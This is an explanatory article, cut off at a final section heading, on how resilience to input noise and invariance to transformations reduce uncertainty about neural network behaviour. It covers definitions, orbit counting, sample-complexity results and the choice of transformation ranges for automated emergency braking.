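# Resilience and invariance as ways to reduce uncertainty about neural network behaviour

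## What behavioural uncertainty, resilience and invariance mean

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cyclist", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers adjust the numbers inside the program until its outputs match a large collection of examples, rather than writing the rule that links inputs to outputs themselves. They then use the program on inputs from outside the collection. It often works very well on these, but its failures tend to be surprising because nobody can tell from the numbers what the program will do with a new input.

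Engineers can make a neural network more predictable by requiring it to be resilient and invariant. A network is resilient if its output stays the same when noise or small errors alter the input, and invariant if its output stays the same when the input changes in a structured way, such as a slight rotation of the whole picture. Engineers can test for both properties, and for some networks they can prove that the properties hold.

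### A deterministic function with uncertain behaviour

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) outlines how engineers might argue that a system containing neural networks is safe. Rueß and Burton point out that there is considerable uncertainty about what a trained network will do, even though it is a deterministic function, which always gives the same output for the same input. In their running example, an emergency brake for cars, a neural network turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, with the positions, outlines and movements of nearby cars and cyclists. Another component assesses the situation, and the system overrides the driver and brakes when a collision looks imminent. Failing to detect a cyclist can cause an accident, and so can braking hard for an object that is not there.

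*Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines a neural network as simple processing elements joined by weighted links. Each element combines the values that reach it, applies a non-linear function (one whose graph is not a straight line) and passes the result on. The weights are numbers that engineers adjust to fit a set of examples, called the training data.

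Most research on resilience concerns classifiers, which are networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier computes a score for each class and labels the input with the highest-scoring class (*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). If the classes are car, cyclist and pedestrian and the scores are −1, 2 and 3, the label is "pedestrian". All the inputs that get the same label form a decision region, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary.

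ISO/IEC and Rueß and Burton both trace the unexpected behaviour to the non-linear functions. A few measurements would fix the value of a straight-line formula everywhere, but a network's graph has a great many bends, so the output at one input is a poor guide to the output at the next. People have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel. Nobody can test every input either, because a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes a much smaller case, in which a model learned a sine wave from examples between −π and π and made wrong predictions outside that range.

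Behavioural uncertainty is what people do not know about how a fixed, trained network maps inputs to outputs, especially inputs they have not tried. Learning more about the network can reduce this uncertainty, unlike the uncertainty in a roll of dice.

Rueß and Burton propose establishing resilience or invariance as an important way to reduce this uncertainty. Testing a network on one photograph shows only how it labels that photograph. If engineers also know that the label stays the same when each pixel's brightness changes by up to one per cent, the test gives them the label for every photograph within that range. Rueß and Burton add that "some uncertainty about outcomes" remains. They do not quantify the reduction or the remaining uncertainty, and they describe their outline as sketchy and speculative in places.

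A deterministic network can still give slightly different outputs for the same input on different machines, or even from run to run, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which comes out as 0 in one order and as 1 in another. Definitions of resilience and invariance normally concern the exact mathematical function, without rounding.

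### Confidence scores and the environment

Suppose a cyclist in a long rain cape crosses in front of the car. Behavioural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the network will label the caped figure "cyclist". It differs from uncertainty about the environment, such as whether someone else is about to step out from behind a parked van, and from the confidence score that the network may attach to its label, such as 72 per cent.

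Classifiers usually get this figure from the softmax function, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. In an example from *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017), scores of −1, 2 and 3 become 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721. The formula does not ensure that these numbers are accurate probabilities. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) gives the usual test of accuracy, which is that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence should be right about 80 per cent of the time. Older image classifiers tended to be overconfident, but the newer ones that Hekler and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2 per cent of the photographs correctly, but the average gap between its confidence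 and its accuracy was 9.4 percentage points.

Confidence scores can be especially misleading far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high confidence there. A confidence score is also an output of the network, so people can be just as uncertain about how it will behave on a new input as they are about the prediction.

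Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured stability by applying six mild changes to each image, including a rotation, a blur and JPEG compression, and counting how often the predicted label stayed the same. This count measures how consistent a network's predictions are without comparing them to the true label. On a set of retinal scans, many of the predictions were stable but wrong.

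For Rueß and Burton, uncertainty about the environment concerns how many objects and people are around, which ones they are and what they intend. Better data is part of the remedy. They remark that five hours of driving on a highway in Alaska represents real traffic less well than driving at the Gate of India. Engineers also limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, weather, lighting and camera positions. Making the network resilient does not remove uncertainty about what is hidden behind a van.

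### Resilience

A perturbation is a change added to the input values, and a norm is a measure of its size. Three norms are common. The maximum norm takes the largest change to any single value, the sum norm adds up all the changes, and the Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line distance. All inputs within distance ε of an input *x* form a norm ball around *x*. A network *f* is resilient at *x* with tolerance ε if its output is the same throughout the ball:

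f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The choice of norm determines which changes to an input count as small. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a tolerance of 0.01 in the maximum norm covers changing every pixel by up to 0.01 at once. It does not cover turning one pixel from black to white, which is a change of size 1. So a network can tolerate faint noise over the whole picture and still fail when a single pixel changes sharply.

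The resilience of a network at *x* is the size of the largest perturbation that leaves its label unchanged, which is the distance from *x* to the nearest decision boundary. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) give an example small enough to check by hand. The classifier takes a single number as input and outputs the label 0 or 1. Its training data are 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. Standard software fitted a rule that assigns label 1 when 0.93198992*x* − 0.64735516 is at least zero, which puts the boundary at about 0.695. The rule classifies all five training examples correctly, but this perfect accuracy doesn't reveal that resilience is only about 0.005 at the input 0.7, compared with about 0.29 at 0.4.

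Much of the literature calls this property robustness, or local robustness, and uses "resilience" for something else. In systems engineering, a resilient system absorbs a disturbance, keeps its essential functions going, recovers, and adapts to cope better next time. Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) favour that wider meaning in *Resilience and resilient systems of artificial intelligence* and complain that authors understand the word very differently. Recovering after a fault differs from tolerating altered inputs. A fixed function has nothing to recover from, because it keeps no trace of the inputs it has processed.

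### One input or the whole network

Resilience is defined for a single input. An input is certified if someone proves that the network's output stays the same under every change to that input within a stated range. Checking whether the output is also correct requires comparing it with the true label. A certificate for one photograph doesn't apply to any other, so a property of the whole network is also useful. Rueß and Burton call a network globally ε-resilient if it is ε-resilient at every possible input.

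Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet this requirement for its labels. Any two inputs can be joined by a straight line, and the line can be divided into steps shorter than ε. If no step may change the label, the inputs at both ends must have the same label. This argument assumes that every point along the line is a possible input. In the one-number example, 0.694 gets label 0 and 0.695 gets label 1, so no useful tolerance holds everywhere. Rueß and Burton also allow a looser reading, in which the outputs need only be similar. That can work for outputs that vary smoothly, such as the estimated distance to a car.

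Researchers have rescued the global property by making no promise near the boundaries. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, demand equal labels only if both inputs have a confidence above a threshold τ:

if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, conf(f(x)) > τ and conf(f(y)) > τ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

An earlier version required high confidence at only one of the two inputs, which they argue was too strict. Suppose a system labels a picture "dog" with 95 per cent confidence, but labels it "cat" with 60 per cent confidence after a few pixels change. The earlier version counts this as a violation. But if the system rejects every answer below 80 per cent, it never acts on the "cat" label, and the newer version allows the case.

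Other definitions also exclude inputs near decision boundaries so that they can make a claim about the rest, but they choose which inputs to exclude differently. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) measures confidence as the gap between the winning score and the next highest, and looks for the smallest gap above which the property holds. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives the classifier an extra class that means "cannot certify", and requires that no two inputs within ε of each other get different ordinary labels. Cheng and colleagues compute a perturbation bound for the whole network, counting only inputs whose winning class leads by a set factor.

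### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

Many harmless changes are far too large for a norm ball. When a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel flips, although a person would hardly notice. It makes more sense to describe such a change by what happens to the picture. A transformation *T* is a structured change with a few parameters, such as a rotation by an angle or a shift by some number of pixels. A network is invariant to *T* if

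f(Tx) = f(x)

As with resilience, this can hold at one input or at all of them.

Some outputs should change when the input does. If a cyclist appears ten pixels further to the right, the label should stay the same, but the bounding box, the rectangle that marks the cyclist's position, should also move ten pixels to the right. This property is called equivariance. It means that f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is a known change to the output that corresponds to the input change T. An emergency braking system needs both an invariant label and an equivariant position. Equivariance can also hold inside a network, in the grids of intermediate values known as feature maps. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) measures whether these maps shift along with the input.

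A set of transformations is a group if it includes doing nothing, if applying any two members in succession is equivalent to applying a single member, and if each member has a member that undoes it. For example, rotations of a square photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into, which here is the photograph in its four positions. A network is invariant to a group if it gives the same output for all inputs in the same orbit, so anyone who knows its output for one position of the photograph knows it for all four.

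The transformations that engineers care about often do not form a group. Rotations of up to 10 degrees do not, because two in succession can add up to 20 degrees. If a classifier of handwritten digits were invariant to these rotations at every input, eighteen 10-degree rotations would turn a 6 into a 9 without changing the label. Invariance to a limited range of angles therefore makes sense only around chosen starting images.

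*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) describes another difficulty with camera movement. In a wrap-around shift, the column of pixels that leaves on the right comes back on the left. These shifts form a group, so each one can be undone. When a real camera turns slightly, one column leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. The lost column cannot be recovered from the new picture alone, and a proof for wrap-around shifts does not cover this case.

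### Consistency and worst-case consistency

Networks are rarely invariant at every input, so researchers measure how often the output survives. Shifman and Weiss give formulas for two measures. Write 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E for an average. Consistency is an average over images *x* and randomly chosen transformations *T* from the allowed range:

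consistency = E over x and T of 1[f(Tx) = f(x)]

Worst-case consistency, which Shifman and Weiss call adversarial robustness, takes the most damaging transformation for each image and averages over images only:

worst-case consistency = E over x of min over T of 1[f(Tx) = f(x)]

Worst-case consistency, the share of images whose label stays the same under every allowed shift, can never exceed average consistency, the share of all shifts that leave the label unchanged. The gap can be wide. Suppose each of 1,000 images has eight allowed shifts, and for 300 of the images exactly one shift changes the label. Then 300 of the 8,000 shifts change the label, so average consistency is 96.25 per cent, but worst-case consistency is only 70 per cent. The average may be good enough if shifts come at random and one bad video frame does little harm, but not if somebody can choose the shift or a single error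 could do serious harm.

Both figures also depend on what counts as the output. Besides the label, Shifman and Weiss examine the list of numbers that a network computes before it produces the label, since other programs often reuse that list. They use the list to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and check whether shifting the input picture changes the match.

Neither formula uses the correct label, so a program that gave every image the same label would score 100 per cent on both. Some researchers therefore report a stricter figure, the share of images labelled correctly under every allowed shift. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), an unmodified image classifier kept its label after 83.7 per cent of random whole-pixel, wrap-around shifts. It labelled 70.4 per cent of the unshifted images correctly, but only 50.9 per cent correctly under every allowed shift.

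## How much uncertainty such a property removes

If a network is invariant, a single test reveals its output for a whole orbit. For very small images, one can count exactly how many tests this saves. Larger images have far too many orbits to test them all, so engineers also need a reason to expect that results from a few orbits will hold for others.

### One answer per orbit

Two orbits of the same group are either identical or have no inputs in common. If they share an input, the group's transformations lead from that input to every member of both, so they are the same orbit. Each input therefore belongs to exactly one orbit, and an invariant network's outputs at one member of each orbit determine the whole function.

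A black-and-white image of 4 by 4 pixels has 16 pixels with two possible values each, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 such images. For a classifier that answers yes or no to each image, someone who knows nothing about the classifier lacks 65,536 bits of information, one for each answer.

Now suppose that the classifier is invariant to wrap-around shifts. There are 16 of them, because the image can move by 0, 1, 2 or 3 pixels horizontally and vertically. There are more than 65,536 / 16 = 4,096 orbits, because some orbits hold fewer than 16 different images. The all-black image looks the same after every shift, so it has an orbit to itself, and the orbit of a chessboard pattern holds only two images. Burnside's lemma, a standard result about groups, states that the exact number of orbits equals the average number of images that a transformation in the group leaves unchanged.

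| Kind of shift | Number of shifts | Images that each one leaves unchanged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Restores every image when done twice | 3 | 256 | 768 |
| Restores every image only when done four times | 12 | 16 | 192 |

For example, a sideways shift by two pixels swaps the pixels in eight pairs. An image looks the same afterwards only if both pixels in each pair match, which leaves 2^8 = 256 possible images. Adding up the number of unchanged images for each of the 16 shifts gives 66,496, and dividing by 16 gives 4,156 orbits. Invariance therefore reduces the unknown information from 65,536 bits to 4,156, or about 6 per cent.

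Rueß and Burton suggest entropy as a measure of behavioural uncertainty. Entropy is the average amount of information, in bits, that someone would gain by learning which classifier the network implements. It matches the counts above only if all possible classifiers are equally likely at the start. Engineers start with less uncertainty because they expect a trained network to treat similar images alike, so invariance may remove fewer bits for them.

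The proportion saved grows with the size of the group, but so does the number of images. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 wrap-around shifts, and invariance to them cuts the number of separate answers by a factor of about 10,000. But the number of possible pictures has 24,083 digits and the number of orbits still has 24,079, so nobody can test one picture from each orbit.

### Fewer examples for the same accuracy

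Learning theorists can also assume that the correct output, or the network's output, changes smoothly with the input. An example then gives some information about nearby inputs as well as about its own orbit. Researchers have worked out how much invariance helps under such assumptions.

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, studied the gap between a classifier's error rate on its training examples and its error rate on new inputs from the same source. They assumed that the classifier's scores never change by more than the input does, and that it classifies every training example correctly by a margin of at least γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then no larger than

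√(2 log 2 · K · N / m) + √(2 log(1/δ) / m)

where *K* is the number of classes, *m* is the number of training examples and *N* is the number of balls of radius γ/2 that it takes to cover all possible inputs. For an invariant classifier, *N* only has to cover one version of each input. With *T* transformations, this can make the first term √*T* times smaller. Invariance to 16 shifts could divide it by four, which is what 16 times as many training examples would do.

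The full saving requires that different transformations produce versions of an input more than γ apart, and that no transformation bring two inputs closer together. If a transformation hardly alters the input, the same ball already covers both versions and invariance saves nothing. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gap, so the real benefit may be smaller than the comparison of limits suggests.

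Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, obtained a more precise result for kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts a number by comparing a new input with all the training examples. They showed that the average squared error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, shrinks in proportion to

(σ²V / n)^(s / (s + d/2))

Here *n* is the number of examples, σ² is the amount of noise, *s* measures how smooth the correct function is, and *V* and *d* are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. A finite group divides *V* by the number of its transformations, so each example counts as that many.

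A continuous group, such as all rotations about an axis, can also lower the dimension *d*. For example, a quantity that varies over the surface of a globe generally depends on latitude and longitude, so *d* is 2. If the quantity is invariant to rotation about the polar axis, it depends only on latitude, so *d* is 1. With *s* = 2, a thousand times more data would divide the error in estimating it by 100 in the first case and by about 250 in the second.

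The gain may be much smaller when data are scarce. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) broke functions down into simple patterns, from coarse to fine. The share of patterns that are invariant approaches 1/|G| as the patterns get finer, where |G| is the size of the group. The share can be much larger among coarse patterns, and the coarsest, a constant, is always invariant. Only the coarse patterns can be learned from small samples, so invariance rules out less. Bietti and colleagues also proved similar gains for small deformations that do not form a group, which matters because limited rotations and camera movements do not form one either.

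Most neural networks are not kernel methods, although Tahmasebi and Jegelka point out that networks behave like them in certain regimes. For two-layer networks, *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee that needs no extra assumptions about the data. The invariant networks are, as a class, no more complex than the corresponding unrestricted networks, so invariance carries no statistical penalty, but this doesn't establish a large benefit.

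All these results assume that the correct answer is invariant. When different versions of an input carry different amounts of information, a predictor that must give the same output for every version can do no better than the best predictor that uses only the least informative version (Karim and Chlon, 2026, *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*). In one of their robot experiments, predictions from one camera ranked the correct outcome 6.6th on average among the candidates, while predictions from another ranked it 23.3rd, so forcing the two to agree would discard the better camera's extra information.

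Invariance does no harm when each version of the input can be worked out from the other. Karim and Chlon give the example of commands to a robot's joints, which engineers can write as target positions or as changes from the current position. Yet ordinary training didn't produce this invariance. A network trained on target positions chose the correct action 53.1 per cent of the time, but only 15.4 per cent when it received the same commands written as changes.

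### Different networks with equal test scores

Training often leaves a network's behaviour on unusual inputs to chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Such a procedure picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

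They illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and *D* separately. For instance, β = 0.5 with *D* = 4 days and β = 0.35 with *D* = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. About 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 36 per cent at the peak of the second. More data from the early weeks would hardly help to distinguish them.

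The same thing happens with image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

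On average, two of these networks gave different labels to 16.0 per cent of the ImageNet test photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in more varied positions and settings, they disagreed on 50.9 per cent. Part of this increase reflects lower accuracy, since two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong labels. Disagreement is still a useful warning. Rueß and Burton describe a common method that trains several networks from different starting points and uses the variation in their predictions to estimate uncertainty.

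More recent systems have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times with different seeds. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on test recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on another collection, Common Voice. The version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on Common Voice.

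This may be less of a problem in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different random seeds gave to the next word or piece of a word. Late in training, these probabilities became more alike again in larger models but not in smaller ones. They also converged sooner for common words than for rare ones.

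A Rashomon set is a set of different models with similar accuracy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan application that one model rejects and another, equally accurate, approves. An invariance requirement shrinks the set by excluding every model that violates it. In the 4 by 4 example, suppose engineers have tested a classifier on 1,000 images, each from a different orbit. This leaves 64,536 answers unknown without invariance, but only 3,156 with it.

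Excluding models in this way need not reduce accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. When they altered the time of day in the records and removed some laboratory tests, the predictions of two versions with different seeds changed by very different amounts. The time of a blood test depends a lot on hospital routine, so a model that relies on it may fail at another hospital. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the timestamps, and therefore invariant to them, predicted equally well on the ordinary test data.

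Requiring invariance can lower the test score if the unwanted clue helps on the test data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Making the classifier invariant to ink would probably lower its test score, even if it made the classifier more useful to patients with unmarked skin. A lower score after adding an invariance requirement may therefore mean either that the requirement is wrong or that the test data contain a clue that will be missing in use.

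Even a correct requirement usually leaves several possible models. In *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), researchers used a program to find formulas that fit measurements, then rejected accurate formulas that broke the laws of thermodynamics. For the more complicated datasets, several formulas of similar accuracy and complexity remained.

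A requirement can also allow small violations. The method in *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification* (2026) finds the range of causal effects that are compatible with the data, and keeps only models *h* for which

average of |h(X) − h(X̃)|² ≤ ε²

where X̃ is the transformed version of the input X. Raising ε admits more models, so researchers can see how much their conclusions depend on exact invariance. However, a small average can hide a few large changes.

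### Useless classifiers and repeated errors

A classifier that gives every image the same label is invariant but useless, so engineers need evidence of accuracy as well as invariance. If the task itself is invariant, only one of the 2^4,156 invariant classifiers in the 4 by 4 example labels every image correctly. Otherwise, some orbit contains two images with different correct labels, and every invariant classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

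Dehghani (2026) similarly warns in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* that averaging a function over an orbit to make it invariant can discard information the task needs. Trained networks sometimes ignore changes that matter even when nobody intended them to, a fault known as excessive invariance.

Even when the requirement is right, an invariant network repeats its errors across an orbit, just as it repeats its correct answers. If it labels a photograph of a cyclist "road sign", it gives the same wrong label to every other photograph in the orbit. The error is easier to find, because a test on any of these photographs exposes it, but it is also more persistent if it goes undetected. Suppose an emergency brake acts only if the network detects a cyclist in at least three out of five video frames. A network whose errors vary from frame to frame may still detect the cyclist often enough.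 If the frames differ only by shifts and the network is invariant to shifts, it will detect the cyclist in all five frames or in none.

### How small changes add up

Engineers might hope to avoid excessive invariance by asking only for invariance to tiny changes. This doesn't work if they ask for it at every input, because small steps add up, just as eighteen 10-degree rotations turned a 6 into a 9 in the previous section. If *R* is a rotation by 1 degree and f(Rx) = f(x) for every image *x*, then

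f(R²x) = f(R(Rx)) = f(Rx) = f(x)

Repeating the argument shows that the label stays the same after a rotation by any whole number of degrees. If the requirement covers all rotations of up to 1 degree, it implies invariance to every rotation, because any angle can be divided into steps of that size. (Real software has to blend neighbouring pixels when it rotates a picture, so many small rotations also blur it. The proof treats rotation as exact.)

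*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) studies networks that multiply the input by a matrix *W*. If repeating one transformation *R* generates the whole group, *W* is invariant to the group exactly when W(I − R) = 0, where *I* is the identity matrix, so one equation covers every transformation in the group. Engineers want invariance to all rotations for microscope pictures of cells, because these have no right way up.

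A handwritten-digit classifier that is fully invariant to rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9, because each becomes the other when turned 180 degrees. A useful classifier must change its label at least once as a 6 turns into a 9, and again as it turns back. At least two of the 360 one-degree steps in a full turn must therefore change the label, so the classifier's consistency, the share of steps that leave the label unchanged, can't exceed 358/360, or about 99.4 per cent.

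The previous section showed that a function resilient to perturbations of size up to ε at every possible input must be constant, assuming that every point on the straight line between two possible inputs is also a possible input. The same result holds if the possible inputs merely form a connected set, meaning one that is all in one piece. Let *A* be the set of all inputs with the same output as some input x₀. Any input within ε of a member of *A* has the same output, so it also belongs to *A*. Any inputs outside *A* would therefore be more than ε away from it, which would split the set of inputs into two pieces. Because the set is connected, *A* contains every input, so the function is constant.

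If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each step can change every pixel by up to the tolerance of 0.01, 100 steps are enough to turn any photograph into any other. Small steps can still connect any two pictures stored with only 256 shades, because neighbouring shades are about 0.004 apart, which is less than the tolerance.

Engineers can avoid the problem by requiring the property only at chosen reference inputs, such as a set of correctly labelled photographs. The network must give every input within ε of a reference photograph the same label as that photograph. It doesn't have to do so around the altered photographs, so the chain stops after one step. Two reference photographs with different labels must still be more than 2ε apart, or some input would lie within ε of both and need two labels.

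Another solution, used in the definition by Athavale and colleagues, is to require equal labels only for nearby inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Any path from a confident "car" to a confident "cyclist" must then cross a low-confidence zone more than ε wide, where the requirement does not apply. The one-number classifier from the previous section had its boundary at about 0.695, so a tolerance of 0.1 would need a zone such as 0.64 to 0.75, which contains the training example 0.7. A network that is never confident meets the requirement trivially, so engineers also have to report how many realistic inputs fall outside the low-confidence zone.

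### How much of the input space the proofs cover

Restricting the property to reference inputs leaves most other inputs without a guarantee. Suppose someone has certified a million greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with a tolerance of 0.01 for every pixel. Each proof covers at most 0.02 of each pixel's brightness range, and so at most 0.02^10,000 of the space of all pictures. Together the million proofs cover less than one part in 10^16,983 of that space. If the network is also invariant to all 10,000 wrap-around shifts, they still cover less than one part in 10^16,979.

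These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect, because nearly all of that space is pictures that look like random noise, which no camera will ever produce. But the proofs may miss most realistic photographs too. A proof for one photograph taken from a moving car usually doesn't cover another taken a fraction of a second later, because at least one pixel will have changed by more than one per cent of the brightness range.

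The number *N* in the bound by Sokolić and colleagues, which counts the balls needed to cover all the inputs, is one measure of the difficulty. It can grow exponentially with the number of values in the input, and Bietti and colleagues show that invariance doesn't remove this kind of growth. If the correct function is only known to have limited slope, the squared error in their setting shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+1)), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the number of input values. For a 4 by 4 image, halving the error takes about 360 times as many examples. Invariance to 16 shifts helps at most as much as having 16 times as many examples, which reduces the error by about 28 per cent. For a 28 by 28 image, halving the error would take more than 10^118 times as many examples. Learning is feasible in practice because real tasks have much more structure than this worst case.

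A random sample of test photographs can still support a statistical conclusion. If engineers certify 900 out of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, they can expect to certify roughly 90 per cent of new photographs from the same source. This is an estimate of how often new proofs would succeed, not of how many new photographs the existing 900 proofs cover. To guarantee the result for a particular new photograph, the system would have to run the proof again on that photograph, and even then the proof would not show whether the label was correct. The estimate also assumes that the new photographs come from the same source, and this assumption matters again when a safety argument needs a numerical bound on the failure rate.

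## Choosing the transformations and their ranges

Engineers have to choose the set of changes that each invariance requirement covers. If they leave out a change that happens on the road, their tests and proofs won't show how the network handles it. If they include a change that ought to alter the output, the network can meet the requirement only by giving wrong answers.

### From operating conditions to numbers

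An operational design domain usually describes conditions in words, such as "paved roads, daylight, camera behind the windscreen". Engineers have to turn these words into parameters, each with a range. For example, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera's position with three coordinates and its orientation with three angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping up or down) and roll (tilting sideways). A requirement might then cover every yaw angle from 0 to 5 degrees.

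The effect of a small yaw depends on the focal length, which is the distance from the lens to the image sensor, measured here in pixel widths. A point straight ahead of the camera appears at the centre of the picture. If the camera turns by an angle *a*, that point moves away from the centre by

shift = f · tan(a)

With a focal length *f* of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera by 0.1° shifts the centre of the picture by 1.75 pixels, and turning it by 1° shifts the centre by 17.5. The full formula that Durand and colleagues derive gives the same shift at the centre but larger shifts elsewhere. A point 500 pixels to one side of the centre moves by about 22 pixels when the camera turns by 1°, so the turn also stretches the picture slightly.

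The range of angles depends on what can move the camera. If its bracket holds it to within 0.1°, a range of two pixels covers mounting errors at the centre of the picture. If the car turns at 20° per second and the camera records 30 frames per second, the car turns by about 0.67° between frames, which shifts the picture by about 12 pixels. If software shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width before the network processes it, the shift is about 3 pixels.

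Changes in position are harder to convert. If the same camera moves 10 cm sideways, an object 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels, but one 50 metres away shifts by only 2. No single shift describes both, and the movement may also reveal something that was hidden behind a van. Durand and colleagues avoid both problems by considering flat surfaces, such as traffic signs and runways, with nothing in front of them.

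Weather can rarely be described by a formula, so engineers often divide it into categories. Rueß and Burton describe tests that sort inputs by attributes such as snow and rain. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, so such tests aim to cover every combination of only a few attributes at a time. There are 760 ways to pick two of the twenty attributes and set each to yes or no, and each picture covers 190 of them.

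Engineers also need to decide how much fog or blur to include. One possible limit is the point where people can no longer recognise the object. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) takes its title from this idea.

### What each family of changes covers

| Family | What engineers specify | What it describes well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded noise | A maximum size | Sensor noise and small errors in brightness | Movement of the camera or of objects |
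| Affine changes (shift, rotation, scaling, shear) | Up to six numbers | A camera that tilts sideways | Perspective, such as the far edge of a sign looking shorter |
| Perspective changes | Camera angles and position | A flat surface from a new viewpoint | Objects that hide one another |
| Weather and lighting | Brightness and contrast, or categories such as snow | Conditions that engineers can simulate or photograph | Conditions that nobody thought to include |
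| Rewording of text | Rules for rewriting | Common ways to phrase the same request | Phrasings outside the rules |

Some camera movements change the picture in simpler ways than others. Durand and colleagues show that rolling the camera rotates the picture exactly and that, for a level camera above flat ground, moving sideways produces a shear, which slants the picture. Moving forward expands nearby ground faster than distant ground, so it is not a plain zoom.

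Tolerance to one family of transformations is weak evidence of tolerance to another. Durand and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier on 100 images and proved that its label stayed correct for 61 of them under any roll of up to 5°. For the same range of pitch, which changes the perspective, they proved this for only 5 images.

A single noise ball that also contained the rotated pictures would be too large. When a black letter on a white page rotates, some pixels at its edge go from black to white. That is a change of 1 in the maximum norm, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible picture. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large, because every photograph is within 0.5 of a uniformly grey picture, which would then need all their labels at once.

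A rotation has a single parameter, so the rotated versions of a picture form a curve in the space of all pictures. A noise ball around the picture has as many dimensions as there are pixel values, and almost none of the pictures in it could be produced by a rotation. Durand and colleagues point out that limits on the network's output calculated over the whole ball are therefore too loose to prove anything useful.

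Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate a related problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of size 19 in the Euclidean norm. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so any Euclidean tolerance that includes the noise also includes the pineapple. If the picture has 224 by 224 pixels and three colour values per pixel, the noise changes each value by only about 5 per cent of its range.

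Text has no obvious norm at all, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while rewriting all of it may change nothing. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) instead defines an invariance mapping as a rewriting Φ that leaves an ideal model's output unchanged:

π\*(x) = π\*(Φ(x)) for every input x

Here π\* is the ideal model, and "unchanged" may mean the same wording, the same meaning or the same final answer. For example, a rewriting might turn an active sentence into a passive one. Nobody has the ideal model, so in practice people have to judge which rewritings meet this definition.

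### Where a change alters the correct answer

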